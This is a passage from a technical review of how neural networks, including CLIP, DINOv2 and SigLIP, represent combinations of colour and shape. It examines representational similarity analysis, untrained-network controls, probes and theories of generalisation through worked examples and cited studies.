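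Reaching the ceiling doesn't prove that a template is correct. The mixed code with a conjunctive share of 20% has a compositional score of 0.991, so with a ceiling of 0.99 it would look purely compositional. If a ceiling calculated across different networks is low, the networks may really have different codes, in which case more images won't raise it.

### Layers and untrained networks

Haputhanthri and colleagues found a higher compositional than conjunctive score in every layer of all three models. Agreement across a network's layers counts as only one result, because the layers all process the same images and each layer adds an update to the previous layer's embedding. If the update is at right angles to the embedding and has a tenth of its squared length, successive embeddings have a cosine of 0.95, and their similarity matrices will usually be almost the same. If 30 layers were independent,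 the chance that all of them favoured the compositional template by luck would be about one in a billion, but the chance is much higher when the layers are this similar.

Testing many layers also makes it more likely that at least one will score high by chance. To correct for this in a permutation test, the analyst can apply each shuffle to all layers at once and record the highest score among them. An observed score is then significant only if it exceeds nearly all of these highest scores.

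None of these tests shows that the network learned its code. A network with random weights preserves some of the resemblance between similar images, so its compositional score could be high, reliable and significant in a permutation test. Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated that random layers can also create a conjunctive part, so exceeding the additive null is not evidence of learning either.

The necessary control is an untrained network with the same architecture, images and analysis. One set of random weights could be unusual, so the analyst should use several. With 19 untrained copies, a trained network that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1/20. In a vision-language model, randomising all the weights shows the effect of all the training, while randomising only the language model and keeping the trained vision encoder shows what the language model's training added. Haputhanthri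 and colleagues don't describe an untrained control for their similarity analysis, so readers can't separate the effect of training on the scores from that of the images and the architecture.

### What to report

A reader can judge an analysis of this kind if the report states:

- the feature values, the number of images per conjunction, what varied between images, and any text prompt
- which embeddings and layers the analyst used, any centring or standardising, and the similarity measure
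- the numerical values of the templates, the matrix entries included, the type of correlation, and the correlation between the templates
- the average similarity of pairs with the same colour, the same shape and neither, for each layer
- the conjunctive share from independent sets of images, with an interval and the range expected under the additive null
- the noise ceiling and how the analyst estimated it
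- whether the intervals come from resampling images, feature values or trained networks
- the same results for the raw pixels and for several untrained networks

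## Why a similarity matrix does not fix the computation

Even a similarity matrix that is reliable and clearly differs from an untrained network's may reveal little about what the network computes. Two networks can compute the same function and have different matrices, so a difference between matrices need not matter for the task. A match doesn't show that two networks work the same way either, because networks that compute different functions can have similar matrices.

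### The same function with different matrices

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, demonstrate the first problem with a network of only four neurons. The stimuli are directions, like compass headings, so each is a point $x$ on a circle. Neuron $i$ has a preferred direction $w_i$ and the activity

$$h_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x)$$

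A neuron's activity is 1 for its preferred direction and falls to 0 for directions 90° or more away. The four preferred directions are φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°, where the angle φ is arbitrary.

The four stimuli are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. For φ between 0° and 90°, the embedding of the first is (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ) and that of the second is (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0). Both embeddings have length 1, and their similarity is sin φ cos φ. The other pairs of neighbouring stimuli have the same similarity.

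| φ | Embedding of 0° | Embedding of 90° | Similarity of neighbours | Similarity of opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | (0.97, 0, 0, 0.26) | (0.26, 0.97, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

A linear readout recovers the stimulus perfectly for every φ. It multiplies each neuron's preferred direction by its activity and adds the results. With φ at 45°, for example, the stimulus at 0° activates the neurons that prefer 45° and 315°, and the readout gives

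$$0.71 \times (0.71,\, 0.71) + 0.71 \times (0.71,\, -0.71) = (1,\, 0)$$

up to rounding. This works because every stimulus lies between two neighbouring preferred directions, which are at right angles, so the activities of those two neurons are the stimulus's coordinates along two axes. Turning the axes changes the coordinates but not the point they describe.

The two extreme matrices are the templates for two colours and two shapes. In order around the circle, the four stimuli are red L, red T, blue T and blue L, so neighbours share one feature value and opposites share none. When φ is 0°, each neuron prefers one conjunction, and the matrix is the conjunctive template. When φ is 45°, each neuron prefers one feature value (red, T, blue or L), and the matrix is the compositional template. The 45° network has a compositional score of 1 and a conjunctive score of 0.816, and the 0° network has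 these scores reversed, yet both reproduce every stimulus perfectly.

### When the matrix stays the same

As noted earlier, rotating all the embeddings together leaves their dot products unchanged. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that this is also the only way for the similarities of all possible pairs of stimuli to stay the same. Let $h(x)$ be the original embedding of a stimulus and $\tilde h(x)$ its embedding after a change such as turning the preferred directions. The matrix stays the same only if there is a single rotation or reflection $O$ such that

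$$\tilde h(x) = O\,h(x) \quad \text{for every stimulus } x$$

Turning the preferred directions in the four-neuron network does not meet this condition. The embeddings of neighbouring stimuli are 90° apart at φ = 0° and 60° apart at φ = 45°, so no rotation can turn one arrangement into the other. This happens because of the cut-off at 0, which makes different neurons output 0 as φ changes. Without the cut-off, turning the preferred directions would rotate the embeddings, and the matrix would not depend on φ.

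The choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect. If two stimuli are 10° apart and activate the same two neurons, their similarity is cos 10°, or 0.98, whatever the exact value of φ. An analyst who tested only such pairs would find no difference between the networks.

The researchers also prove that the two networks perform equally well on any task that respects the symmetry of the stimuli. The network with turned neurons responds to each direction exactly as the original responds to that direction turned back by the same angle. Once the readout is turned too, the average error is therefore the same, provided that all directions are equally common, turning a direction turns the correct answer with it, and the penalty for an error depends only on its size. Noise doesn't change this conclusion as long as it depends on the stimulus only through the neurons' activity.

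The conclusion does not extend to tasks that treat some directions differently from others. Suppose the network must answer "yes" to red L and blue T and "no" to red T and blue L. With φ at 0°, a readout that adds the activities of the red L and blue T neurons gives 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With φ at 45°, the code is a sum of parts, so the embeddings of the two "yes" objects have the same sum as those of the two "no" objects. Any linear readout therefore has the same total output for both pairs, and it can't give both "yes" objects a higher value than both "no" objects.

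### Trained networks

A hand-built network of four neurons is an extreme case, and adding neurons reduces the effect. For neurons that respond to half the circle, as here, the similarity of neighbouring stimuli varies with φ over a range of

$$\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

when the number of neurons $n$ is a multiple of 4. The range is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for 16. If the neurons respond to narrower ranges of directions, however, the similarities can vary noticeably even with many neurons.

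Training can also produce networks that behave as if they had only a few neurons. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained two-layer networks to reproduce their inputs. In networks with 15 hidden neurons, noisy training lined the neurons up along four directions. These directions kept drifting as training continued, and the similarity matrix drifted with them. A penalty on activity had a related effect by silencing all but four neurons.

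The researchers then trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of a single handwritten character. The hidden neurons came to respond most strongly to particular rotation angles, their preferred angles, although the networks were not given the information that only rotation varied. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity of two images 25° apart correlated at 0.76 with the estimated offset of the preferred angles. The reconstruction error had no clear relation to the offset (r = 0.03). The similarity between two networks' matrices decreased as the difference between their offsets increased (r = −0.91). Some variation between retrained networks can therefore be arbitrary with respect to the task.

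The evidence from large networks is weaker. In three pretrained vision models, including DINOv2, the similarity matrix for rotated images also depended on the starting angle. But Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present this only as proof that the effect can occur. They do not show that the different matrices were equally useful for the models' tasks, and rotations are probably not all equivalent for object recognition.

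### Letters and other discrete features

Letter shapes have no continuous symmetry like that of the circle. Rotating the preferred directions by 45° changes a neuron's preference from "red L" to "red", but the stimuli cannot be rotated in the same way, because the set contains no object halfway between a red L and a red T. The only possible symmetries exchange whole labels, such as swapping red and blue across all the letters.

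Exchanging labels in this way can't change a compositional or conjunctive score. Two objects of the same colour still match in colour after the exchange, so the entries of the similarity matrix move within their groups. The templates, their correlations with the matrix, and the conjunctive share all stay the same. Real letters also aren't fully interchangeable, since some are more common than others. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's argument therefore gives no specific reason to distrust the scores for a set of coloured letters.

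It may still matter for continuous properties of those letters, such as hue. Suppose a network represents hue with four neurons like those above and adds a separate shape vector of length 1. If the four ink colours are 90° apart on the colour circle, the compositional score for four colours and four shapes is 1 when each neuron responds most strongly to one of the inks. It drops to 0.91 when the neurons' preferred hues are halfway between the inks. The conjunctive share is 0 in both cases because the code is a sum of colour and shape parts. This example treats all hues alike, but photographs contain more blue skies than purple ones, so the preferred hues of a network trained on them may not be arbitrary.

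### Different functions with similar matrices

Different computations can also produce similar matrices, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a mechanism from a good match. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built networks that classified images by completely different features but still had similar matrices.

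They first trained VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, on photographs in ten categories such as dogs, ships and airplanes. They measured the distance between its embeddings of each pair of categories, then looked for ten positions in the image plane, one for each category, whose pairwise distances followed the same pattern. By searching random positions and then making small adjustments, they found arrangements whose distances had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the network's. They then added a single pixel to every image at its category's position and trained other copies of VGG-16 on these images.

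The new networks learned to rely on the pixel. They classified test images perfectly when the pixel was present and were close to chance when it was absent, while the original network did equally well either way. Yet on images with the pixel, their similarity structure matched the original network's about as well as two normally trained networks match each other. The match was much lower when the researchers placed the pixels so that their distances were unrelated or negatively related to the original network's. It was also low for all the pixel networks on images without the pixel.

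Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques shown 3,200 images in eight categories. A network that relied entirely on a patch of five by five pixels matched the macaque data as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. Such a match isn't hard to arrange with only eight categories, because there are just 28 distances to match and the researchers could choose 16 coordinates for positioning the patches.

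In both experiments they chose the positions to produce the match, which shows that a misleading match is possible but not that it is common. Their last experiment addresses this by placing the pixels without using brain data. They used images of human and animal bodies and faces and of natural and artificial objects, and positioned the pixels by hand according to the obvious hierarchy of these categories. Pixels for animate categories were close together, and those for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained on these pixels matched scans of the human visual cortex as well as normally trained networks did, and networks trained on randomly placed pixels did significantly worse.

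This result is more worrying because many properties could follow such a hierarchy. Photographs of dogs and cats tend to resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles photographs of ships. Two systems that used different properties could therefore have similar matrices without anyone planning it. The researchers say that misleading matches are probable, but acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether such properties explain the matches in published studies.

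More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes a useful check, in which researchers simulate data from each candidate model and see whether their evaluation identifies the right one. In the paper's simulations, the evaluation identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets (comparisons among three items). The equivalent check for compositional and conjunctive codes is to calculate the scores of known codes. As the earlier comparison showed, a mixed code and a multiplicative code can have identical scores.

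### Features that take up little variance

A network can also compute two features equally well but represent one of them much more strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks on lists of 32 bits. The networks had to report an easy feature, the value of one bit, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The two features were statistically independent, and each had its own output.

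The networks learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then examined the last layer before the outputs, where only a linear readout remains for either feature, and measured how much of the embeddings' variance they could predict from each feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these results for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. The researchers also plotted the embeddings along the two directions with the most variance and saw two clusters that differed in the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one.

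The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "either but not both", or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate patterns, and the measure for the hard feature alone doesn't count all of them. Counting every pattern of the relevant inputs and also training the hard feature first eliminated the gap.

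Similarity scores make the imbalance in variance larger. Suppose a feature with two equally common values explains a share $a$ of the embeddings' variance. It contributes $+a$ to the dot product of two centred embeddings when the stimuli agree on the feature and $-a$ when they don't, so its contribution to the variance of the similarities is proportional to $a^2$. With shares of 50% and 5%, the easy feature contributes 100 times as much as the hard one. If the remaining variance is spread thinly over many dimensions, a template for the easy feature would score about 0.99 and a template for the hard feature about 0.10. These scores would mislead most analysts, because the network reports both features equally well.

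The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature with networks trained on only one of them. In the similarity analysis, networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

The same bias can affect a noise ceiling based on agreement between networks or people. If two networks compute a hard feature in incompatible ways, this difference lowers the ceiling as if it were noise. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing the feature.

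Similar biases appeared in convolutional networks and transformers, and in transformers the features the network had to report first also tended to take up more variance. But the size of the bias depended on the architecture, the task and the training method, and its direction sometimes reversed.

### How a conjunction can disappear

The hard feature in these experiments is a conjunction. With two inputs, whether the sum is odd depends on the combination, and neither input alone helps to predict it. With four inputs, even knowing three doesn't help. The yes-or-no task with coloured letters has the same structure as the two-input case. So the networks computed a conjunction perfectly even though the answer accounted for only about 5% of their variance.

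A small conjunctive part of a code can barely change its similarity matrix. An example is a compositional code with one unit each for red, blue, L and T, plus a fifth unit whose value is 0.1 for red L and blue T and −0.1 for red T and blue L.

| | Without the fifth unit | With the fifth unit |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, one shared feature value | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| Similarity, none shared | 0 | 0.005 |
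| Compositional score | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Conjunctive share | 0 | 2% |
| Can a linear readout solve the yes-or-no task? | No | Yes |

A readout that weights the fifth unit by 10 and the others by 0 gives 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The network could therefore solve the task using the fifth unit, even though the compositional score still rounds to 1.000 with that unit included.

Even the conjunctive share might not reveal it. In the earlier simulation with two sets of images, chance alone produced shares with a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, so a true share of 2% would be well within the range of chance variation. The network could still use the fifth unit reliably if images differed mostly along other directions in the embedding space.

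A conjunction can also be absent from one layer and appear in the next. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds the activities of the red and L units, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to 0. Its output is 1 for a red L and 0 for the other three letters, even though the first layer has a conjunctive share of 0. A compositional matrix at one layer therefore does not rule out conjunctive processing in later layers.

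Lampinen and colleagues mention homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. The encrypted numbers can look unrelated even when the original numbers are similar, yet the decrypted result is still correct. The example shows that useful computation doesn't require similar inputs to have similar embeddings, though nobody expects a vision-language model to work this way.

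### What similarity structure does constrain

Defenders of the method can reply that similarity structure still limits what a network can do with its embeddings. Schütt and colleagues point out that the full matrix of distances captures what information is available to any linear decoder. If two codes have the same dot products for a set of stimuli, one code is a rotation of the other. Rotating the weights of a readout in the same way then gives exactly the same outputs:

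$$(Ow)\cdot(Oh) = w\cdot h$$

Each layer of a typical network starts by computing weighted sums of this kind, so the next layer can compute the same sums from either code.

This makes an exact compositional matrix informative. If the contrast $d$ has length 0, no linear readout of that layer can solve the yes-or-no task. The two versions of the four-neuron network have different matrices and allow different linear readouts. They are equivalent only for tasks that don't require the missing readouts. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth accept that distinguishing such codes can be useful, and say they are not arguing against similarity matrices.

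The fifth unit is harder to dismiss because it does change the matrix, though only very slightly. Whether a readout can use this unit depends on the amount of noise in its direction. Analysts can account for this by rescaling the embeddings so that noise is equal in all directions before computing distances. This makes a small but reliable conjunctive part more prominent.

Researchers can train a linear classifier to separate red L and blue T from red T and blue L, as Grootswagers and colleagues did with their matched groups of patterns. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the conjunctive information is available, even if it contributes little to the similarities. The network may still not use it.

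The other part of the defence is that controlled stimuli rule out many alternatives. Dujmović and colleagues consider similarity analysis useful for comparing data with templates that follow from a clear hypothesis. They criticise its use on matrices from complex systems that process natural images, where almost any feature could produce the match. Haputhanthri and colleagues used the safer template comparison, and a stray pixel could hardly have determined the result with their controlled images of single letters.

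Controlled stimuli rule out only the alternative explanations that someone has thought of. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing more varied sets of images and designing stimuli for which the competing explanations predict different results. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later paper on the same simulations, also recommends manipulating images in ways that follow from a theory. For coloured letters, one could vary the brightness of each ink independently and check whether the embeddings of red letters remain similar to each other. One could also replace the letters with other shapes of equal area. If the pattern persists, fewer explanations remain, but the results still come from simple objects on plain backgrounds and may not extend to photographs.

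## Testing whether the network uses the code

A similarity matrix describes a network's embeddings, but the network may not use everything they contain. Researchers can test what it uses by removing parts of the embeddings, or by checking whether it succeeds and fails on the cases expected under each code.

### Removing the feature parts

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, removed parts of the embeddings of CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. CLIP turns each image or caption into a single vector and compares the vectors by their cosine. The researchers used scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and proceeded as follows:

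1. They averaged the embeddings of all scenes containing something red to get a vector for "red", and did the same for every other feature value.
2. They averaged the embeddings of all scenes containing a red cube to get a vector for that object, and did the same for every other object.
3. From each scene's embedding, they subtracted the vectors of its four feature values or those of its two objects.
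4. They trained new linear probes on what was left, some to name the feature values in the scene and one to name the objects.

The sum of the four feature vectors explains up to 84% of the variance in the caption embeddings and 71% in the image embeddings. The image figure depends on giving each feature value a separate vector for each position, and it is only 30% otherwise. Replacing the feature vectors with object vectors raises the figures to 92% for captions and 84% for images, so the part specific to conjunctions adds only 8 and 13 percentage points.

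The probes gave the following accuracies. A scene counts as correct only if the probe ranks everything present above everything absent, so guessing would score close to zero.

| | Captions: feature values | Captions: objects | Images: feature values | Images: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full embedding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CLIP without feature vectors | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
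| CLIP without object vectors | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, wrong feature vectors subtracted | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Untrained network, full embedding | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Untrained network without feature vectors | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

After the subtraction, the probes could identify most of the objects but hardly any feature values. They could therefore detect a red cube in a scene without detecting that the scene contained something red. This is possible because a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the embedding's values. Without the feature vectors, red objects have nothing in common on average for the probe to detect, although each still has its own vector.

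Objects remained decodable after the average embedding for each feature value was subtracted. This is informative because a pure sum of feature vectors would have left nothing to decode. The near-total loss of feature values is less informative, because a linear probe relies on differences between average embeddings, and the subtraction removes almost exactly those differences. The same loss occurred in the untrained network.

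Uselis and colleagues also subtracted the vectors of the wrong feature values, assigned by a fixed random permutation. This did little damage, so subtracting just any vector of similar size does not explain the losses. However, this control can also raise accuracy. In the untrained text encoder, subtracting the wrong object vectors raised object accuracy from 0.60 to 0.93, probably because the same wrong vector was always subtracted for a given object and so identified that object.

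The untrained network also limits what we can conclude about learning from the image result. The untrained network's object accuracy fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 without the feature vectors, so an image encoder with random weights already has a conjunctive part that a probe can read. The contrast is clearer for captions, where accuracy was 0.26 in the untrained network and 0.99 in CLIP.

### How a small part can carry the binding

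A red L with a blue T and a red T with a blue L have the same sum of feature parts, so whatever distinguishes the two scenes must be in the remainder, however small it is.

Suppose the earlier compositional code has a fifth unit, which is 0.1 for red L and blue T and −0.1 for red T and blue L. If the network adds up its object vectors, the first four units are 1 for both scenes, and the fifth is 0.2 for one scene and −0.2 for the other. If other properties of the image shift the fifth unit at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, its sign identifies the right scene about 98% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.4, accuracy falls to 69%. The conjunctive share is 2% in both cases, so the difference in accuracy comes only from the noise.

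The probes show that this information is available in CLIP's embeddings, but CLIP seems to make little use of it. When it matches images with captions, it often behaves as if it had only a list of the feature values present. Uselis and colleagues suspect that the image and text encoders each build the conjunctive part in their own way, so the two conjunctive parts don't match for new combinations.

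To test this, they trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its objects' feature values, then tested them on scenes containing only new objects. In the predicted image embeddings, probes correctly identified the feature values for 97% of scenes but the objects for only 17%. For captions, the figures were 100% and 21%. Two other kinds of predictor did no better. CLIP's conjunctive part therefore looks more like an arbitrary list of conjunctions than the product of a simple rule, though a rule that none of these predictors could learn would give the same result.

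### Models that learn a rule

The researchers then asked whether a model of this type can learn to bind features in combinations it has never seen. They trained pairs of transformers from scratch, one to embed scenes of up to two objects and the other to embed descriptions of a feature value or an object. Each model trained on 10% to 90% of the possible objects, and the test scenes contained only the remaining objects.

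With enough training objects, the models recognised new ones almost perfectly. With 400 possible objects, they needed to train on about half. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to near perfect as the training share increased from 30% to 40%. Feature values alone required much less training.

To describe how these models combine features, Uselis and colleagues fitted three formulas to the scene embeddings. With $c_1$ and $s_1$ for the first object's colour and shape, $c_2$ and $s_2$ for the second's, and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, they are

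$$\text{additive: } A = u_{c_1} + v_{s_1} + u_{c_2} + v_{s_2}$$

$$\text{products within objects: } A + a^1_{c_1}\odot b^1_{s_1} + a^2_{c_2}\odot b^2_{s_2}$$

$$\text{one product: } A + a^1_{c_1}\odot b^1_{s_1}\odot a^2_{c_2}\odot b^2_{s_2}$$

The additive formula predicted the feature values of new scenes well but failed on objects. Both formulas with products did much better, and the last did best, especially when there were many possible objects. Across about 500 trained models, those that generalised better also fitted the last formula better. When the researchers applied this formula to CLIP and to the vision model DINOv2, it recovered feature values but almost no objects.

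The superscripts in the last formula show that "red" has different vectors in the first and second positions, and the formula can bind features only because of this. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so if both objects used the same vectors, the product for a red L and a blue T would equal that for a red T and a blue L. Both product formulas also include the additive terms, so the models that generalise have a mixed code rather than a purely multiplicative one.

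The additive formula can't represent binding, so the comparison shows that some interaction between features is necessary and that simple products are a good approximation. Another smooth interaction might fit equally well. The correlation across models also doesn't show that products cause generalisation, because more training data could have improved both.

### What each code predicts for new combinations

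The models that generalise best multiply their features, even though the earlier sections linked compositional codes to generalisation. These findings are compatible because a network has to generalise in two places. Its encoder must give a new combination a sensible embedding, and a later readout must respond correctly to that embedding. A multiplicative rule helps the encoder, while the readout benefits from embeddings made of parts it has already learned to use.

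Lippl and Stachenfeld worked out a theory for the readout. They assume fixed embeddings and a readout that learns one weight per unit by gradient descent, starting from zero. Among all the weights that fit the training data, this procedure finds those with the smallest sum of squares. For a conjunction in the training data, the readout's output is

$$f(c,s) = f_1(c) + f_2(s) + f_{12}(c,s)$$

apart from a constant. For a new conjunction, the training data contain nothing about the last term, so the output is just $f_1(c) + f_2(s)$. This holds however conjunctive the code is, as long as similarities depend only on which features match. A readout of this kind therefore can't extend a rule that depends on the combination itself, such as "yes" to a red L or blue T and "no" to a red T or blue L, to new colours and shapes.

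A conjunctive part reduces accuracy even when the task is a plain sum. Suppose every colour and shape has a numerical value, and the readout must report the total. The shared set consists of $p$ colours and $p$ shapes with the same values. The training data include every object whose colour or shape is in the shared set, and the test uses objects with neither. The values average zero overall and within the shared set.

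Let $S$ be the salience of colour, which is the share of the embeddings' stimulus-related variance due to colour alone. Shape has the same salience, which leaves $1 - 2S$ for the conjunction. Now take a colour with value $v$ outside the shared set. It appears in $p$ training objects, one with each shared shape. Let $g$ be the colour's contribution to the output and $h_w$ the contribution of its conjunction with shared shape $w$. Producing a given contribution from a weakly represented part requires larger weights, so the squared weights add up to

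$$\frac{g^2}{S} + \sum_w \frac{h_w^2}{1-2S}$$

The contributions of the shared shapes average zero, so the conjunctions have to supply $v - g$ on average. Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives

$$\frac{g}{S} = \frac{p\,(v-g)}{1-2S} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g = m\,v, \qquad m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

For a test object with values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the conjunction contributes nothing, so the output is $m(v_1+v_2)$. The readout fits the training objects exactly but shrinks its outputs for new objects by the factor $m$. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak, because the conjunctive part has learned some of what the colour and shape parts should have learned.

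For example, with $S$ = 0.4 and $p$ = 1, a colour worth 3 contributes only 2 to the output, and its conjunction with the shared shape contributes the other 1. An object whose colour is worth 3 and whose shape is worth 2 then gets an output of 3.33 instead of 5.

The next table compares this shrinkage with the compositional score that the same code would have in the design with four colours and four shapes, assuming the templates include the diagonal.

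| Conjunctive share | $S$ | Compositional score | $m$ for $p$ = 1 | $m$ for $p$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.991 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.926 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.632 | 0 | 0 |

A code with a compositional score of 0.99 can therefore produce estimates that are a third too low for every new total. The conjunctive share predicts this error much better than the score does, but the error also depends on the training data. With four shared values instead of one, the same code produces estimates that are only 11% too low.

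Shrinkage is less harmful when only the sign of the output matters. In the opening example, where a readout learns shape from red L, red T and blue L, a purely compositional code gives the correct output of +1 for the new blue T. With a conjunctive share of 20% the output is about 0.47, and with 50% it is 0.14. Both outputs have the right sign, but noise can more easily reverse a small output.

The formula also applies to multiplicative codes. If any two different colours have a similarity of ρ, and so do any two different shapes, then $m$ = ρ for $p$ = 1. This kind of readout therefore cannot generalise from a multiplicative code with unrelated feature values (ρ = 0). Another set of weights could recover the shape of every object, but the readout uses the smallest weights that fit the training data, and these are different.

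### When a conjunctive part helps

Lippl and Stachenfeld studied a task that needs conjunctions because a context determines which of two features matters. For example, the rule could be to classify coloured letters by colour on a white background and by shape on a black one. A sum of separate contributions from background, colour and shape cannot implement this rule, but it can if it also includes contributions from each pairing of background with colour and of background with shape. That sum extends to new letters if the training data contain all of those pairs.

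Whether the readout learns this solution depends on the code and the training data. In the hardest version of the task, the context alone predicted the answer for two thirds of the training examples. Readouts tended to learn this shortcut and memorise the exceptions, so they failed on every test example unless the code represented pairs strongly enough. In an easier version, the context predicted the answer for only nine sixteenths of the training examples, and readouts generalised with a much wider range of codes. A purely compositional code is therefore not always best for generalisation.

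### Tests in deep networks

The theory assumes that embeddings are fixed, but in real networks they change during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested its predictions on deep convolutional networks trained on pairs of handwritten digits, and on deep residual networks and Vision Transformers trained on pairs of photographs. For the addition task, each digit or type of photograph had a value, and the networks had to output the sum of the pair's values.

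All three kinds of network underestimated the size of the totals for new combinations, and their average answers rose roughly in proportion to the correct ones. The convolutional networks underestimated less when the digits were farther apart, which also makes the code less conjunctive. Distance had a much smaller effect in the Vision Transformers. More shared values generally reduced the underestimation too, as the formula predicts. In the task with a context, the networks did better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest one.

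But the exact formula did not hold. In the convolutional networks, salience changed considerably during training, and its initial value predicted only the direction of the effect. In a separate test, some simple networks added new values perfectly when the shared set contained the two extreme values, although the theory predicts shrinkage in that case. In 1,800 networks trained to represent position, shape and size separately, higher salience was not associated with smaller errors. Their codes deviated strongly from the theory's assumption that similarity depends only on which features match. An analyst can use $m$ to see why a small conjunctive part might matter, but not to predict a particular model's accuracy.

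### What each code predicts for binding errors

If a network sums compositional object vectors, it should often swap features between objects, and it should make more errors as the objects share more features. A network with conjunctive vectors may make errors too, but there is no particular reason to expect those errors to be feature swaps.

According to the theory that Haputhanthri and colleagues rely on, which Musslick, Nurisso and their colleagues helped develop, this interference also limits how much a system can process in parallel. Processing the items one at a time avoids the interference.

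Behavioural results fit the prediction. Besides the decline in scene descriptions that Campbell and colleagues found, Huang and colleagues note similar trends in counting, search and analogy tasks. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which models describing one cell of a grid puzzle mixed in elements from neighbouring cells. These errors became much rarer when the models received each cell as a separate image.

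Uselis and colleagues found a related effect within the embeddings. They edited a scene's embedding by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's, then looked for the scene whose own embedding was most similar. With CLIP, this retrieved the intended scene every time when the two objects in a rendered scene had no feature value in common, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or shape.

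One explanation is interference between overlapping vectors. Another is that CLIP's embedding records that something is red without doubling the red part when there are two red objects. Subtracting one red object's vector would then remove "red" entirely, even though the other red object remains. Weaker edits often worked better for such scenes, which fits both explanations.

Researchers can't identify a network's code just from whether it swaps features between objects. A network with a purely compositional code can avoid these errors by keeping its object vectors separate, and a network with conjunctive patch embeddings can make them if it loses the binding information when it combines the patches. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure which binding information is present at each stage.

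### Measuring binding information with probes

Huang and colleagues measured it in DINOv2. Their images contained 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, and they asked how much a probe could learn about which objects were present beyond what the list of feature values reveals. The answer depended heavily on the type of probe:

| Embedding | Probe | Share of the binding information recovered |
|---|---|---|
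| Single summary vector | Linear | 0.8% |
| Single summary vector | Quadratic | 37.9% |
| Single summary vector | Deep network | 42.4% |
| All patch embeddings | Attention with quadratic readout | 94.1% |

A quadratic probe can multiply units by each other. In one version, the researchers built the probe for each object from a colour part $U$ and a shape part $V$, and used the same $U_{red}$ for every red object and the same $V_L$ for every L. Apart from a constant, its output for the summary vector $x$ was

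$$(U_{red}\,x)\cdot(V_L\,x)$$

This probe performed only slightly worse than one with separate weights for each object. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the summary vector encodes objects conjunctively.

But a sum of parts could produce the same result if the parts include position. Suppose the network has one unit for "red on the left", another for "red on the right", and likewise for L. A red L on the left and a blue T on the right give the lists (1, 0) for red and (1, 0) for L, whose dot product is 1. A red T on the left and a blue L on the right give (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose dot product is 0. The quadratic probe therefore detects the red L perfectly, although no unit represents a conjunction of colour and shape.

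If each arrangement appears equally often in both orders, a linear probe can't tell the two kinds of scene apart, because the units have the same averages for both. So when a quadratic probe succeeds and a linear one fails, the multiplication may happen in the probe rather than in the network. The CLIP result is stronger evidence for a conjunctive part, because linear probes could still decode objects after the feature vectors were removed.

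Probes can also fail when the information is present. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested probes on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, without changing its weights. Each image contained a small target, a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle, among 10 to 50 distractors. The probe had to classify the target's colour and shape. They then made a second version of each image by swapping the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which left the number of each colour and shape unchanged. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both versions.

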